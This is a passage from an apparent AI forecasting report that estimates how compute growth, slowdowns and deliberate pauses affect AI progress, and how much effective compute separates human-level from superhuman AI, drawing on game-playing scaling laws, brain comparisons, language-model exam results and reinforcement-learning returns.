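Several of the inputs take a long time to obtain. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the fast memory that goes with them, and a new factory takes years to build. When a component is scarce, spending more mostly raises its price until new factories open. Connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it, so some developers install gas turbines on site. A shortage of any one input can delay the whole project, because even a finished data center can't train a model until it has power.

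Money becomes a limit if spending keeps multiplying each year. A company that spends $10 billion on a cluster and raises its spending 2.5-fold a year would spend about $156 billion three years later and almost $1 trillion after five. Very few companies could pay that from their existing businesses, so the growth rate would come to depend on investors or on revenue from the agents.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI progress. It measured progress by time horizon, a metric used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. An AI agent's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a person would need. The time horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

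In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, an agent's time horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it, and the only input to algorithmic progress is the compute spent on experiments. Ideas may get harder to find as research advances, in which case a constant amount of experimental compute brings slower and slower progress. Between 2018 and 2025, the time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. From these trends and the model's assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the two growth rates must be proportional, so if research compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would too.

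Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, so the effect of compute alone should appear as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. A single slope for both families explained 91 percent of the remaining variation across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude of compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because all the Llama models used the same training text, which left the larger ones further from the compute-optimal split. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95 percent. They do not regard the test as decisive, because it covers only two families and some of the flattening remained.

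The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its spending on compute, in which growth slows from about 2028. It predicts that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend suggests. For 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because the easier ones would be reached before the slowdown.

That pattern makes a short interval less likely, because superhuman ability comes after human level by definition. Suppose again that the gap is 1,000-fold in effective compute. If compute grows 3.75-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, closing the gap takes 2.9 years. If growth in compute halves (to about 1.9-fold a year) and algorithmic progress keeps its pace, it takes 3.9 years. If algorithmic progress also slows in the same proportion, as Whitfill and colleagues expect, it takes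 5.7 years.

Their result depends on compute being the bottleneck in research. The model excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without more chips, but human-level agents might bring one about. The spending projections also date from 2025, and more recent evidence points to faster progress, at least for now. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a graph of pretraining loss that shows a remarkable acceleration over the past year or so. Progress could be fast in 2026 and still slow down in 2028, but an interval that begins before the slowdown could also end before it.

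### Choosing to wait

A developer can also delay a run that it could start. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the security of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to other projects, including alignment. If the run starts in January and lasts seven or eight months, pretraining will end in August or September 2027.

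Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's modelling the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The two assessments concern different things, since a six-week pause can erase a company's lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the technology arrives.

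The effect is small because more chips are delivered during the pause and researchers keep improving the methods that the postponed run will use. Unused chip time is lost, but the chips remain available. For a run close to the best duration given by the formula, these improvements can make up for most of the delay. If chips and algorithms together improve about fourfold a year, as in Epoch AI's figures, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 17 percent more useful compute per day. A run that would have taken seven and a half months then needs only about 6.4 months to reach the same total, so it finishes about eight days late instead of 42.

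This calculation is a little generous to the developer because it assumes that new chips and methods arrive smoothly and that the company has them in place by January. Anthropic's transfer of staff would also slow research somewhat. But the company can use the freed chips productively in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would spend the time and compute on their later stages of training, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another replied that using such a public statement as cover would be egregious and that someone inside would probably expose it.

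During a longer pause, more unused improvements would build up. If a developer stopped large runs for a year while its stock of chips grew 3.75-fold, its next run could use the extra hardware and better algorithms to make up part of the lost time in one large step. The developer would still lose whatever it might have learned or earned from the models it skipped, and the large step could be dangerous because testers would have no intermediate model to study. The developer would make up much less of the lost time if it also paused chip purchases and research.

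Waiting periods after training have a larger effect than the six-week postponement, because they apply to each new model. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the transition, would delay it by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effect on superintelligence itself, and finds a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delays are this short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

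Limits on research itself would slow progress more. Larsen and Dean propose that companies shift most of their compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in ability driven by AI doing AI research) by a year. The cap would limit experiments as well as training runs, so developers would have fewer new algorithms to use when it ended. They could then move their chips back to research and recover some of the lost time.

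## How much compute separates human level from superhuman level?

The examples above used a 1,000-fold gap in effective compute as a placeholder. Estimates of the real gap range from less than tenfold to many millions-fold, and it is the most uncertain input to the forecast. Researchers can check the growth of compute against a decade of records, but nobody has trained a generally superhuman system. Estimates of the gap therefore rely on analogies with games in which programs overtook people, the evolution of the human brain, and the exam results of language models.

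How to measure the gap between human and superhuman level is open to dispute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same improvement can look large on one measure and negligible on another. A success rate can't exceed 100 percent, so the difference between a very large model and a smaller one eventually disappears. A chess rating can keep rising, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute. But even a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so further gains in rating are worth nothing to someone who only wants to beat people.

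In Fogelson and colleagues' simplified model of a benchmark, halving the error rate takes about 90 times the training compute, so cutting errors to a tenth would take about three million times the compute. Their reasoning also implies that the length of task an agent can finish, its time horizon, is inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so doubling the time horizon should also take about 90 times the compute. But the time horizon that METR measures doubled about every seven months, and at tenfold growth a year, effective compute rises less than fourfold in that time. The formula covers only the gains from predicting text better, so it probably misses most of what reinforcement learning adds. Relying on it would overestimate the compute gap between human and superhuman level by several orders of magnitude.

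### Decades in chess, months in Go

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess programs took about four decades to get from beginner level to beating the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and that backgammon programs took about two decades to cross the human range. Grace concluded that narrow AI usually crosses this range slowly and that general AI would probably take some time too. She also warned that board games are similar enough to one another that they could all be exceptions.

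Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, put numbers on the climb. From 1957 to 2019, chess programs went from novice level to far beyond the best humans, and the computing power they used during play grew about 100-million-fold. The standard scale of playing strength is the Elo rating, on which one player's lead over another predicts the result:

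expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 percent. In the records that Thompson and colleagues collected, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go, enough to score 80 percent against the weaker program. The IBM team that planned Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, had assumed a gain of 200 points for the same increase. The chess program Stockfish 13 was rated 665 points above the highest human rating ever reached. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that lead corresponds to about 560 times the computing power.

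These figures are for computing power used during play, not training. Most of the older chess programs had no training run, because people wrote their rules by hand. Hardware and programming improved over the same years, so their effects are hard to separate. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88 percent of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but they also cite a study in which a modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994. Better programming can evidently replace a lot of hardware, so 242 points is probably too much to credit to computing power alone. Grace gives a lower range of 30 to 60 points per doubling, or 100 to 200 per tenfold increase.

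Go programs were still below the best players when Grace wrote in January 2015. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) reports that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from the rules alone by playing against itself. According to Google DeepMind (2017), after three days of training it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, and after 40 days it overtook a version that had beaten the world's top player, Ke Jie. *truth from zero* (2017) puts its final rating at 5,185, more than 1,500 points above the best human.

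Five months between beating a professional and beating one of the greatest players suggests a small gap. In a 2021 discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked whether AGI would follow the same pattern, with years spent reaching the level of an average person and then a few months to pass everyone. Another replied that the length of the crossing depends on which people we count. Go programs spent decades overtaking people who had never trained seriously. If everyone trained hard, this commenter guessed, about ten stones would separate an unusually weak player from the best. Stones measure handicaps in Go: the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number that makes the game even shows the difference in strength. The commenter also estimated that around AlphaZero's level, doubling the size of the model was worth about one stone. Ten stones then take ten doublings:

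2¹⁰ = 1,024, or about 1,000 times the parameters

Go programs went from human to superhuman level in only months, which the commenter attributed to a sudden increase in the effort going into Go. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue when it beat Lee Sedol. The developer of a human-level agent will already be spending heavily, so it won't be able to make another jump that large.

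That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because methods also improved quickly. Google DeepMind reports that the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol ran on 48 of its specialised chips, while the much stronger AlphaGo Zero ran on four. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later program, learned about 50 times as efficiently as Facebook's ELF. A developer that cannot multiply its budget by thousands might still find a method that needs only a fiftieth of the compute.

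### What ten times the compute buys in a game

The stone-per-doubling figure was a rough guess, but experiments on smaller games provide a way to check it. These experiments use AlphaZero-style programs, which judge positions with a neural network, search ahead through possible moves, and improve by playing against themselves.

For *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros trained agents on Connect Four and Pentago, two games in which players try to line up pieces. They varied the width of the network from 4 to 256 neurons and repeated each training run six times. They then rated 1,326 Connect Four agents and 714 Pentago agents through matches against one another, and compared them with players that make perfect or nearly perfect moves. Playing strength grew as a power of model size and of training compute:

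strength ∝ size^0.88, when training is long enough not to be the limit

strength ∝ compute^0.55, when model size suits the budget

An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength, so ten times the compute adds 400 × 0.55 = 220 points. Doubling the size of the model adds about 106. Both trends continued until the agents came close to perfect play.

A contributor to the forum thread *“Indefinite improvement” for AlphaZero-like engines* used European tournament records to convert stones to Elo points. One rank, which is roughly one stone, is about 100 points wide for a strong amateur (1 dan) and about 200 near the top of the European scale (7 dan). If the Connect Four result carried over to Go, doubling the model's parameters would add a full stone at 1 dan but only half a stone at 7 dan. A ten-stone range with five stones of each width would span 1,500 points, and crossing it would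 take about 14 doublings, or 18,000 times the parameters instead of 1,000.

Converting size into compute widens the range again. A model 1,000 times larger trained on the same amount of data takes 1,000 times the compute. Under the square-root rule for language models, it would also get 1,000 times the data, so it would take a million times the compute. In the games Neumann and Gros studied, the best model size grows as compute to the power of about 0.62, so the larger model would take about 70,000 times the compute. The same ten stones could therefore require about three, five or six orders of magnitude more training compute.

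Returns are steeper in Hex, another board game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) describes about 200 AlphaZero-type models trained on boards from three to nine cells wide. The models gained about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the gains were smooth. Larger boards needed predictably more compute for the same quality of play, which matters for general intelligence because it is a far larger problem than any board game. Neumann and Gros could not explain why Hex differed from their own games, but they suggest it might be because the Hex networks grew in depth as well as width.

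The same pattern appears in single-player games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on the video games Starpilot and Craftax and treated each pair of agents as opponents. The agent that scored higher on the same level won. Ten times the compute added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Trends from small runs predicted the results of runs up to 100 times larger, whereas the usual measure, average game score, did not extrapolate reliably.

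In chess, Go, Connect Four, Pentago, Starpilot and Craftax, a tenfold increase in compute adds between 220 and 250 points. This rate alone does not determine how much compute separates human from superhuman level, because the human range spans a different number of points in each game. For several of these games, nobody has measured that range.

Larger models do not always play better. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, agents got worse beyond a certain size. Many lines of play in these games lead to the same few endings. The large networks became better at judging those endings and worse at judging early positions, which matter more. Oware agents with different training settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not what limited the large agents. Zheng and colleagues found that the best model size for Craftax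 does not always grow with compute, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.

A program can also cross the human range without further training, by using more compute to choose each move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates KataGo's strength with different numbers of playouts, the simulated continuations it examines before each move. Without search, its network was rated about 2,738, the level of a weak professional. Beyond 128 playouts a move it was superhuman, and with 512 it reached about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. That took about 500 times the running compute. Gaining the same 1,762 points through training would take 100 million times the compute at 220 points per tenfold increase, or about 3,300 times at the Hex rate. Search works this well in Go because the program can simulate exactly what each move does, which an agent running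 a company can't do for its decisions.

The distance beyond human level looks much smaller in handicap stones than in Elo points. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, a leading professional, beat KataGo two games to one with a handicap of only two stones. If one stone is worth one doubling of parameters, KataGo's lead over him corresponds to about four times the parameters. A lead of 600 Elo points, at 106 points per doubling, corresponds to about 50 times. Three games are a small sample, but top professionals are evidently closer to the best programs in stones than their hopeless record in even games suggests.

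### From Elo points to the human distribution

Elo points are of little use for measuring ability outside games. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research therefore measures progress in standard deviations of human ability. In a profession of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone three above ranks about 2,700th. Someone five above would be slightly better than the best person in the profession.

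Between hours 15 and 40 of one AlphaGo Zero training run, the program's rating rose from 2,400, about the level of the 1,000th best human, to 4,000, somewhat above the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with 2.7 times the compute, which would be more than four per tenfold increase. Greenblatt's estimate for Go is lower, at two to four, because both ratings come from a single run rather than from two models that each make the best use of their compute. The final, larger AlphaGo Zero apparently needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

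The correction may need to be larger. In that run the program gained 1,600 Elo points with 2.7 times the compute, while at the Hex rate the same gain would take about 1,600 times the compute. Different games and rating pools explain some of the difference, but even a rate of two standard deviations could be too high. Greenblatt himself suspects that without search during play the rate would be closer to one standard deviation.

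### Brains

Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives an estimate that does not depend on games. Human brains have about three times as many synapses (connections between neurons) as chimpanzee brains. If a synapse is like a parameter, and the larger brain also gets three times the training data, as compute-optimal scaling recommends, then the difference in training compute is about ninefold. Tom Davidson's 2023 report on the speed of AI takeoff treats this as a factor of about ten. People can do far more than chimpanzees, so perhaps another tenfold increase would produce an AI equally far beyond people.

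Judging by differences among people, tripling the size of the brain does not seem to be enough to explain the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Brain size has a correlation of only about 0.3 with intelligence, so it accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation. One standard deviation of brain size is about 12 percent of volume, so tripling the volume is an increase of nearly ten standard deviations. If each adds 0.3 standard deviations of intelligence, the total gain should be about three, or 45 IQ points. But a person whose IQ is 45 points below average usually still learns to speak, which chimpanzees never do. Evolution may also have reorganised the brain in ways that a synapse count doesn't measure.

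Culture is another possible cause of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People 50,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, but no writing, farming or science. Later generations could do more because each one built on what earlier ones had learned. On this view, a modest increase in brainpower was enough for our ancestors to start accumulating knowledge, and most of the visible difference from chimpanzees came later. A language model already gets this knowledge from its training text, so making the model larger would not provide that benefit again. AI agents might begin to accumulate knowledge of their own much faster than people do, but we can't estimate how much compute that would take from the size of the human brain.

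Even the weak correlation implies steep returns, because people's brains differ so little in size. A tenfold increase in brain volume is about 20 standard deviations, which would add six standard deviations of intelligence. If developers split ten times the compute between model size and data, model size grows only 3.2-fold and the gain is three standard deviations. Allowing for other uncertainties, Greenblatt estimates a gain of two to six standard deviations per tenfold increase in training compute. Grace made a similar calculation for chess and got roughly 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size, compared with her figure of 30 to 60 for doubling a chess program's hardware.

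Both calculations extend a trend among people of ordinary brain size to brains ten times, or at least twice, as large. The correlation may also have other causes, since ageing shrinks the brain and impairs thinking in other ways, and harmful mutations could do the same. On the other hand, a larger model usually gets more data, whereas a person with a larger brain does not get more years of experience. Greenblatt gives the comparison little weight, though it raises his overall estimate somewhat.

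### Language models

Language models are closest to the system in the forecast, and they take some of the same exams as people. Measured in standard deviations of human test-takers, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 by 1.2 on the American law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two main parts of a graduate admission test, and 1.9 in calculus. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain was about one standard deviation per tenfold increase, or slightly less. The gains were similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. Results in competitive programming and in a mathematics competition improved by about one standard deviation from o1-preview to o1, and by about the same amount from o1 to o3. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large.

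These comparisons cover a handful of exams and one company's models. Exams also have a top score, so they can't measure gains beyond it. Returns to compute can be lower outside exams. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only model of its time with clearly ten times more effective compute. Its gains looked disappointing, possibly because it was trained with too little reinforcement learning.

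Greenblatt's best guess is that each tenfold increase in effective compute raises AI ability by 1.2 standard deviations, with very wide error bars. This estimate applies to the period after AI systems have taken over AI research, and he thinks returns were probably lower at the 2025 level of ability. The same tenfold increase would also let the developer run three times as many copies, each 1.25 times as fast. A developer who gave up the extra copies and speed would gain only slightly more ability.

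At this rate, going from the median professional to the best takes about 4.2 orders of magnitude more compute, and going three standard deviations further takes another 2.5. Greenblatt also considered a rule based on rank, in which ten times the compute improves a model's rank among professionals 20-fold. Under this rule, going from the median to the best takes 4.6 orders of magnitude. The next three standard deviations would take almost seven instead of 2.5, because people that good would be extremely rare even among the populations of millions of Earths. He considers the rank rule too pessimistic beyond the best human, since Go programs improved much faster than it predicts. But the two rules are hard to tell apart using data from within the human range, where their predictions are nearly the same.

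The definition of superhuman matters at least as much. In a profession of two million, the best person is about five standard deviations above the median. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, an ASI's lead over the best person must be twice that, or about ten standard deviations. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute, that takes more than eight orders of magnitude. If standard deviations are the right scale for the project's rule, 1,000 times the effective compute would bring an AI at the level of a top expert only about a third of the way to ASI.

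*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides newer evidence from a skill in which models are now overtaking experts. It had 20 models and 24 human experts design experiments for eight problems in AI research. The same coding agent carried out all the experiments, so the test measured judgment rather than programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. This means it could reach a given result with less than half the computing time for experiments, not that it needed 2.3 times the training compute.

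The test can be read as evidence of a small gap or a large one, depending on the measure. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, has doubled only every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises 1.8-fold in the time efficiency takes to double and about 16-fold in the time quality takes to double. The problems were also chosen for quick feedback, which much real research lacks.

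### If superhuman AI needs a new method

Estimates from exams assume that superhuman AI will be a continuation of today's models. Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work on the same principles as the brain, expects it to come from a new kind of AI instead of language models. He argues that once such an AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take very little more research, perhaps between zero and 30 person-years. He thinks that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that most of the work on a system that doesn't learn by imitating people comes before the system is useful at all. His example is AlphaZero, which is hard to bring to the level of a skilled human but then takes little extra work to become far better.

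Greenblatt answered with an estimate for Go, in which a skilled player is about two standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program might be 7.5 above it, or three beyond the best person. If each tenfold increase in compute adds two to four standard deviations, he estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. In practice he expects each tenfold increase to add about 1.2 standard deviations, and at that rate it takes nearly 40,000 times as much.

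He also expects developers to use early, weak versions of a new method together with language models, which would spread the progress over a longer period. The earliest version might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match a top expert, and removing that inefficiency would take research. Byrnes replied that today's language models are like the old Go programs, and the new kind of AI is like AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that in this case language models would automate a large share of human work before the new system overtook people, which would take it a year or two on a vast amount of hardware. Byrnes expects a far more abrupt transition.

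Another participant argued that natural selection works through small changes that are useful one at a time, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many parts that each help on their own. An AI with only some of those parts should then already work fairly well. But engineers who copy the brain won't necessarily add its parts in the order they evolved. The last part they understand might be one that all the others depend on.

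In a separate discussion, Byrnes contrasted his figure with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers do over a million person-years of work in one month on the way to superintelligence. A contributor to the scenario replied that parallel work counts for much less than that, but that closing the gap should still take at least thousands of person-years. Leading developers already put hundreds or perhaps a few thousand person-years into AI research each year, and the contributor thought the gap was probably larger than one year of current progress.

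This dispute is more about research effort than hardware. A new method that made superhuman AI possible on existing chips would count as an enormous gain in effective compute, so even a gap of many orders of magnitude could be crossed quickly. The estimates from scaling are informative only if no one finds such a method.

### The estimates side by side

The factors below differ mostly because they cover different ranges of ability. The language-model figures are the most relevant to the forecast, though they rest on little data. The game results are better measured but cover only narrow skills, and the brain comparisons are the weakest evidence.

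| Evidence | Stretch of ability | Implied gap | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | Novice to far beyond the best human | 100 million times | Computing power during play |
| Chess, 242 Elo points per tenfold | Best human to 665 points above | 560 times | Computing power during play |
| Go, one stone per doubling | Weak to best among trained players | 1,000 times | Model size |
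| The same estimate, converted | Weak to best among trained players | 1,000 to 1 million times | Training compute |
| KataGo with more search | Weak professional to 600 points above the best human | About 500 times | Running compute |
| Game scaling laws, 220 to 500 points per tenfold | Best human to 600 points above | 16 to 530 times | Training compute |
| Greenblatt's estimate for Go | Skilled player to 3 standard deviations above the best | 30 to 300 times | Training compute |
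| Synapse counts | Chimpanzee to human | 3 times | Model size |
| The same counts, converted | Chimpanzee to human | About 10 times | Training compute |
| Brain size among people, 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold | Best human to 3 standard deviations above | 3 to 30 times | Training compute |
| Language models, 1 to 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold | Best human to 3 standard deviations above | 300 to 1,000 times | Effective compute |
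| Language models, same rate | Median professional to 3 standard deviations above the best | 5 million to 100 million times | Effective compute |
| Language models, same rate | Best human to the AI Futures Project's ASI | 200 million to 10 billion times | Effective compute |

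## Does more training keep paying off above human level?

Every estimate of the compute gap assumes that extra training keeps making models more capable after they reach human level. This may not hold, because language models get most of their knowledge by learning to predict human text, and the best prediction is what the person would actually write next. A model trained this way might improve quickly until it is about as good as the people who wrote the text and then level off. The trend up to human level would then be a poor guide to later progress.

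A model trained to predict human text can in principle exceed human level. It has to predict text by millions of authors, so it learns more than any one of them knows. Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. For example, a person can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model must factor it, which is far harder than multiplying. Such passages are rare, however, and training on most text rewards a model for matching ordinary human writing.

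Genewein and colleagues treat scaling as one of four routes from AGI to ASI, along with new kinds of AI, large groups of agents, and AI that improves AI. They argue that more compute should produce more intelligence because much of intelligence may be search. Prediction is a search for a hypothesis that fits the data, and planning is a search through possible actions. But brute-force search fails on almost every real problem, including chess, and strong programs rely on learned shortcuts to narrow the search. These shortcuts save compute but can also make programs miss the best answers, so Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns from scaling any one design until researchers improve it.

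They also consider the case where individual systems stop improving near human level. A developer could still use growing compute to run more copies, and they cite an estimate of 25-fold growth a year in the number of AI workers. At that rate, one copy becomes more than 15,000 in three years. Whether so many human-level agents add up to a superhuman organisation depends on how well the work can be divided among them. A large software project divides easily, but a problem that depends on a single insight may not.

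### The supply of text

Under the compute-optimal rule, training text grows with the square root of training compute. If the human-level agent learned from 20 trillion tokens, a successor with 1,000 times the effective compute would need about 6.6 times as much text, or 130 trillion tokens, at the growth rates used earlier. A successor with five million times the effective compute, the low estimate for going from the median professional to well beyond the best, would need about 1,350 trillion. For comparison, DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens.

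Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. Images, sound and video would extend the supply, but people probably can't produce those fast enough either.

A further problem above human level is that even an unlimited supply of human text would contain very few examples of superhuman work. To learn superhuman science by prediction, a model would need a large body of superhuman science to read. Someone would first have to produce it, including any experiments, and the models themselves are the obvious candidates. This would have to happen again each time the models outgrew the material.

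### Learning from a model's own output

Synthetic data, which is text that a model generates for training, makes the next model worse if developers use it carelessly. Suppose a fact appears once in every million tokens of human text. A model that has learned this frequency perfectly will still leave the fact out of a million-token sample about 37 percent of the time, and a successor trained only on a sample without the fact can't learn it. Over several generations of models, rare knowledge disappears and mistakes accumulate. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeated training of this kind leads to a plateau and even to degeneration. Keeping the original human text in the training data limits the damage, but doesn't give the model any ability it lacked.

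Synthetic data can teach a model something new only if the data is better than what the model usually produces. One way to get such data is to spend more compute on each answer. For example, a model might solve a problem once in 100 attempts, and a program might identify the correct solution. The developer then trains the model on that solution so that it succeeds more often and can start on harder problems. AlphaZero similarly searched for better moves than its network first suggested, then trained the network to predict them.

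AlphaZero also relied on self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself. The rules of the game determine who won, and the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the learner never runs out of suitable practice. Something similar can be done outside games by having one copy of a model set problems and another solve them.

Developers can also build simulated tasks, such as a broken program to repair or a fictional company's accounts to put in order, and let agents practise on them. Genewein and colleagues describe DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which learned from a very large set of automatically generated tasks. The rules were simple, but the tasks were difficult because other agents behaved in increasingly complex ways. In the video game Craftax, Zheng and colleagues used 10¹⁹ operations to train one agent, which set a new record of 54.0 percent. This kind of practice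 turns compute into data, so the supply of data can grow with the developer's budget. But agents can learn only what the builders put into the simulation, so an agent trained in a simulated market learns to sell to simulated customers, who may not behave like real ones.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of data might slow progress without stopping it. That seems reasonable for skills that developers can simulate or check.

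### How much does reinforcement learning buy?

Most of this practice is reinforcement learning, and its returns are disputed. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated them from two charts that OpenAI published in 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both charts plot accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, against compute, on a logarithmic axis that covers about a hundredfold range. The first chart uses the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the second uses run-time compute, which the model uses to work out its answers.

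A hundredfold increase in run-time compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points per tenfold increase. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, or roughly 16 points per tenfold increase. The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude:

100 times the run-time compute ≈ 100² = 10,000 times the reinforcement learning

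A later OpenAI chart, which adds o1's successor o3, has a similar slope. Accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 percent as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold, the first 1,000-fold in o1's training and a further tenfold in o3's. With ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 reached the same scores using about a third of the tokens. This matches Ord's rule, which predicts that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning should raise scores as much as a 3.2-fold increase (the square root of ten) in run-time compute.

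According to Ord, each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. He cites estimates that run-time compute would have to rise about 1,000-fold for the same gain, which by his rule means a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. If compute grows fourfold a year and methods don't improve, the millionfold increase takes ten years, while a hundredfold increase in pretraining takes 3.3 years.

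On this account, reinforcement learning looked efficient because developers started with so little of it. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9 percent to the total. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and the next multiplies it by more than nine. Ord thought in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that other leading developers were close to doing so. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training have since begun to match or exceed pretraining in compute.

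This affects estimates of the gap between human and superhuman level. Greenblatt's figure of about one standard deviation per tenfold increase in compute rests partly on the step from o1 to o3. If only reinforcement learning compute increased in that step, as Ord assumes, it took much less compute than the same step would now.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose axes originally had no numbers, though he found a version with relative numbers that confirms the hundredfold range. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost. Methods have probably improved since, especially through better and more varied tasks. Epoch AI points to experiments in which a newer method had more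 than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older one. If that improvement carried over to the largest models, reinforcement learning would be about as effective as run-time compute, and Ord's 10,000-fold increase would shrink to 100-fold. The experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the improvement may not carry over.

A commenter on Ord's essay raised a different objection. Grok 4 had perhaps 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning as an early version of the same model. By Ord's rule, that early version should match Grok 4 if it thinks 100 times as long, which the commenter doubted. Epoch AI likewise observes that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute. A single conversion rate between reinforcement learning and run-time compute therefore can't hold for every task, and it probably understates the value of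 training on the hardest ones.

The method with the steeper slope comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which fits the success rate R after an amount of compute C with this curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91 percent of its total gain at ten times C_mid and 99 percent at 100 times. Near its middle, the curve looks almost straight on a logarithmic chart, and OpenAI's charts may show only that part. Extending the straight line too far would overestimate the success rate, because the curve flattens as it approaches A.

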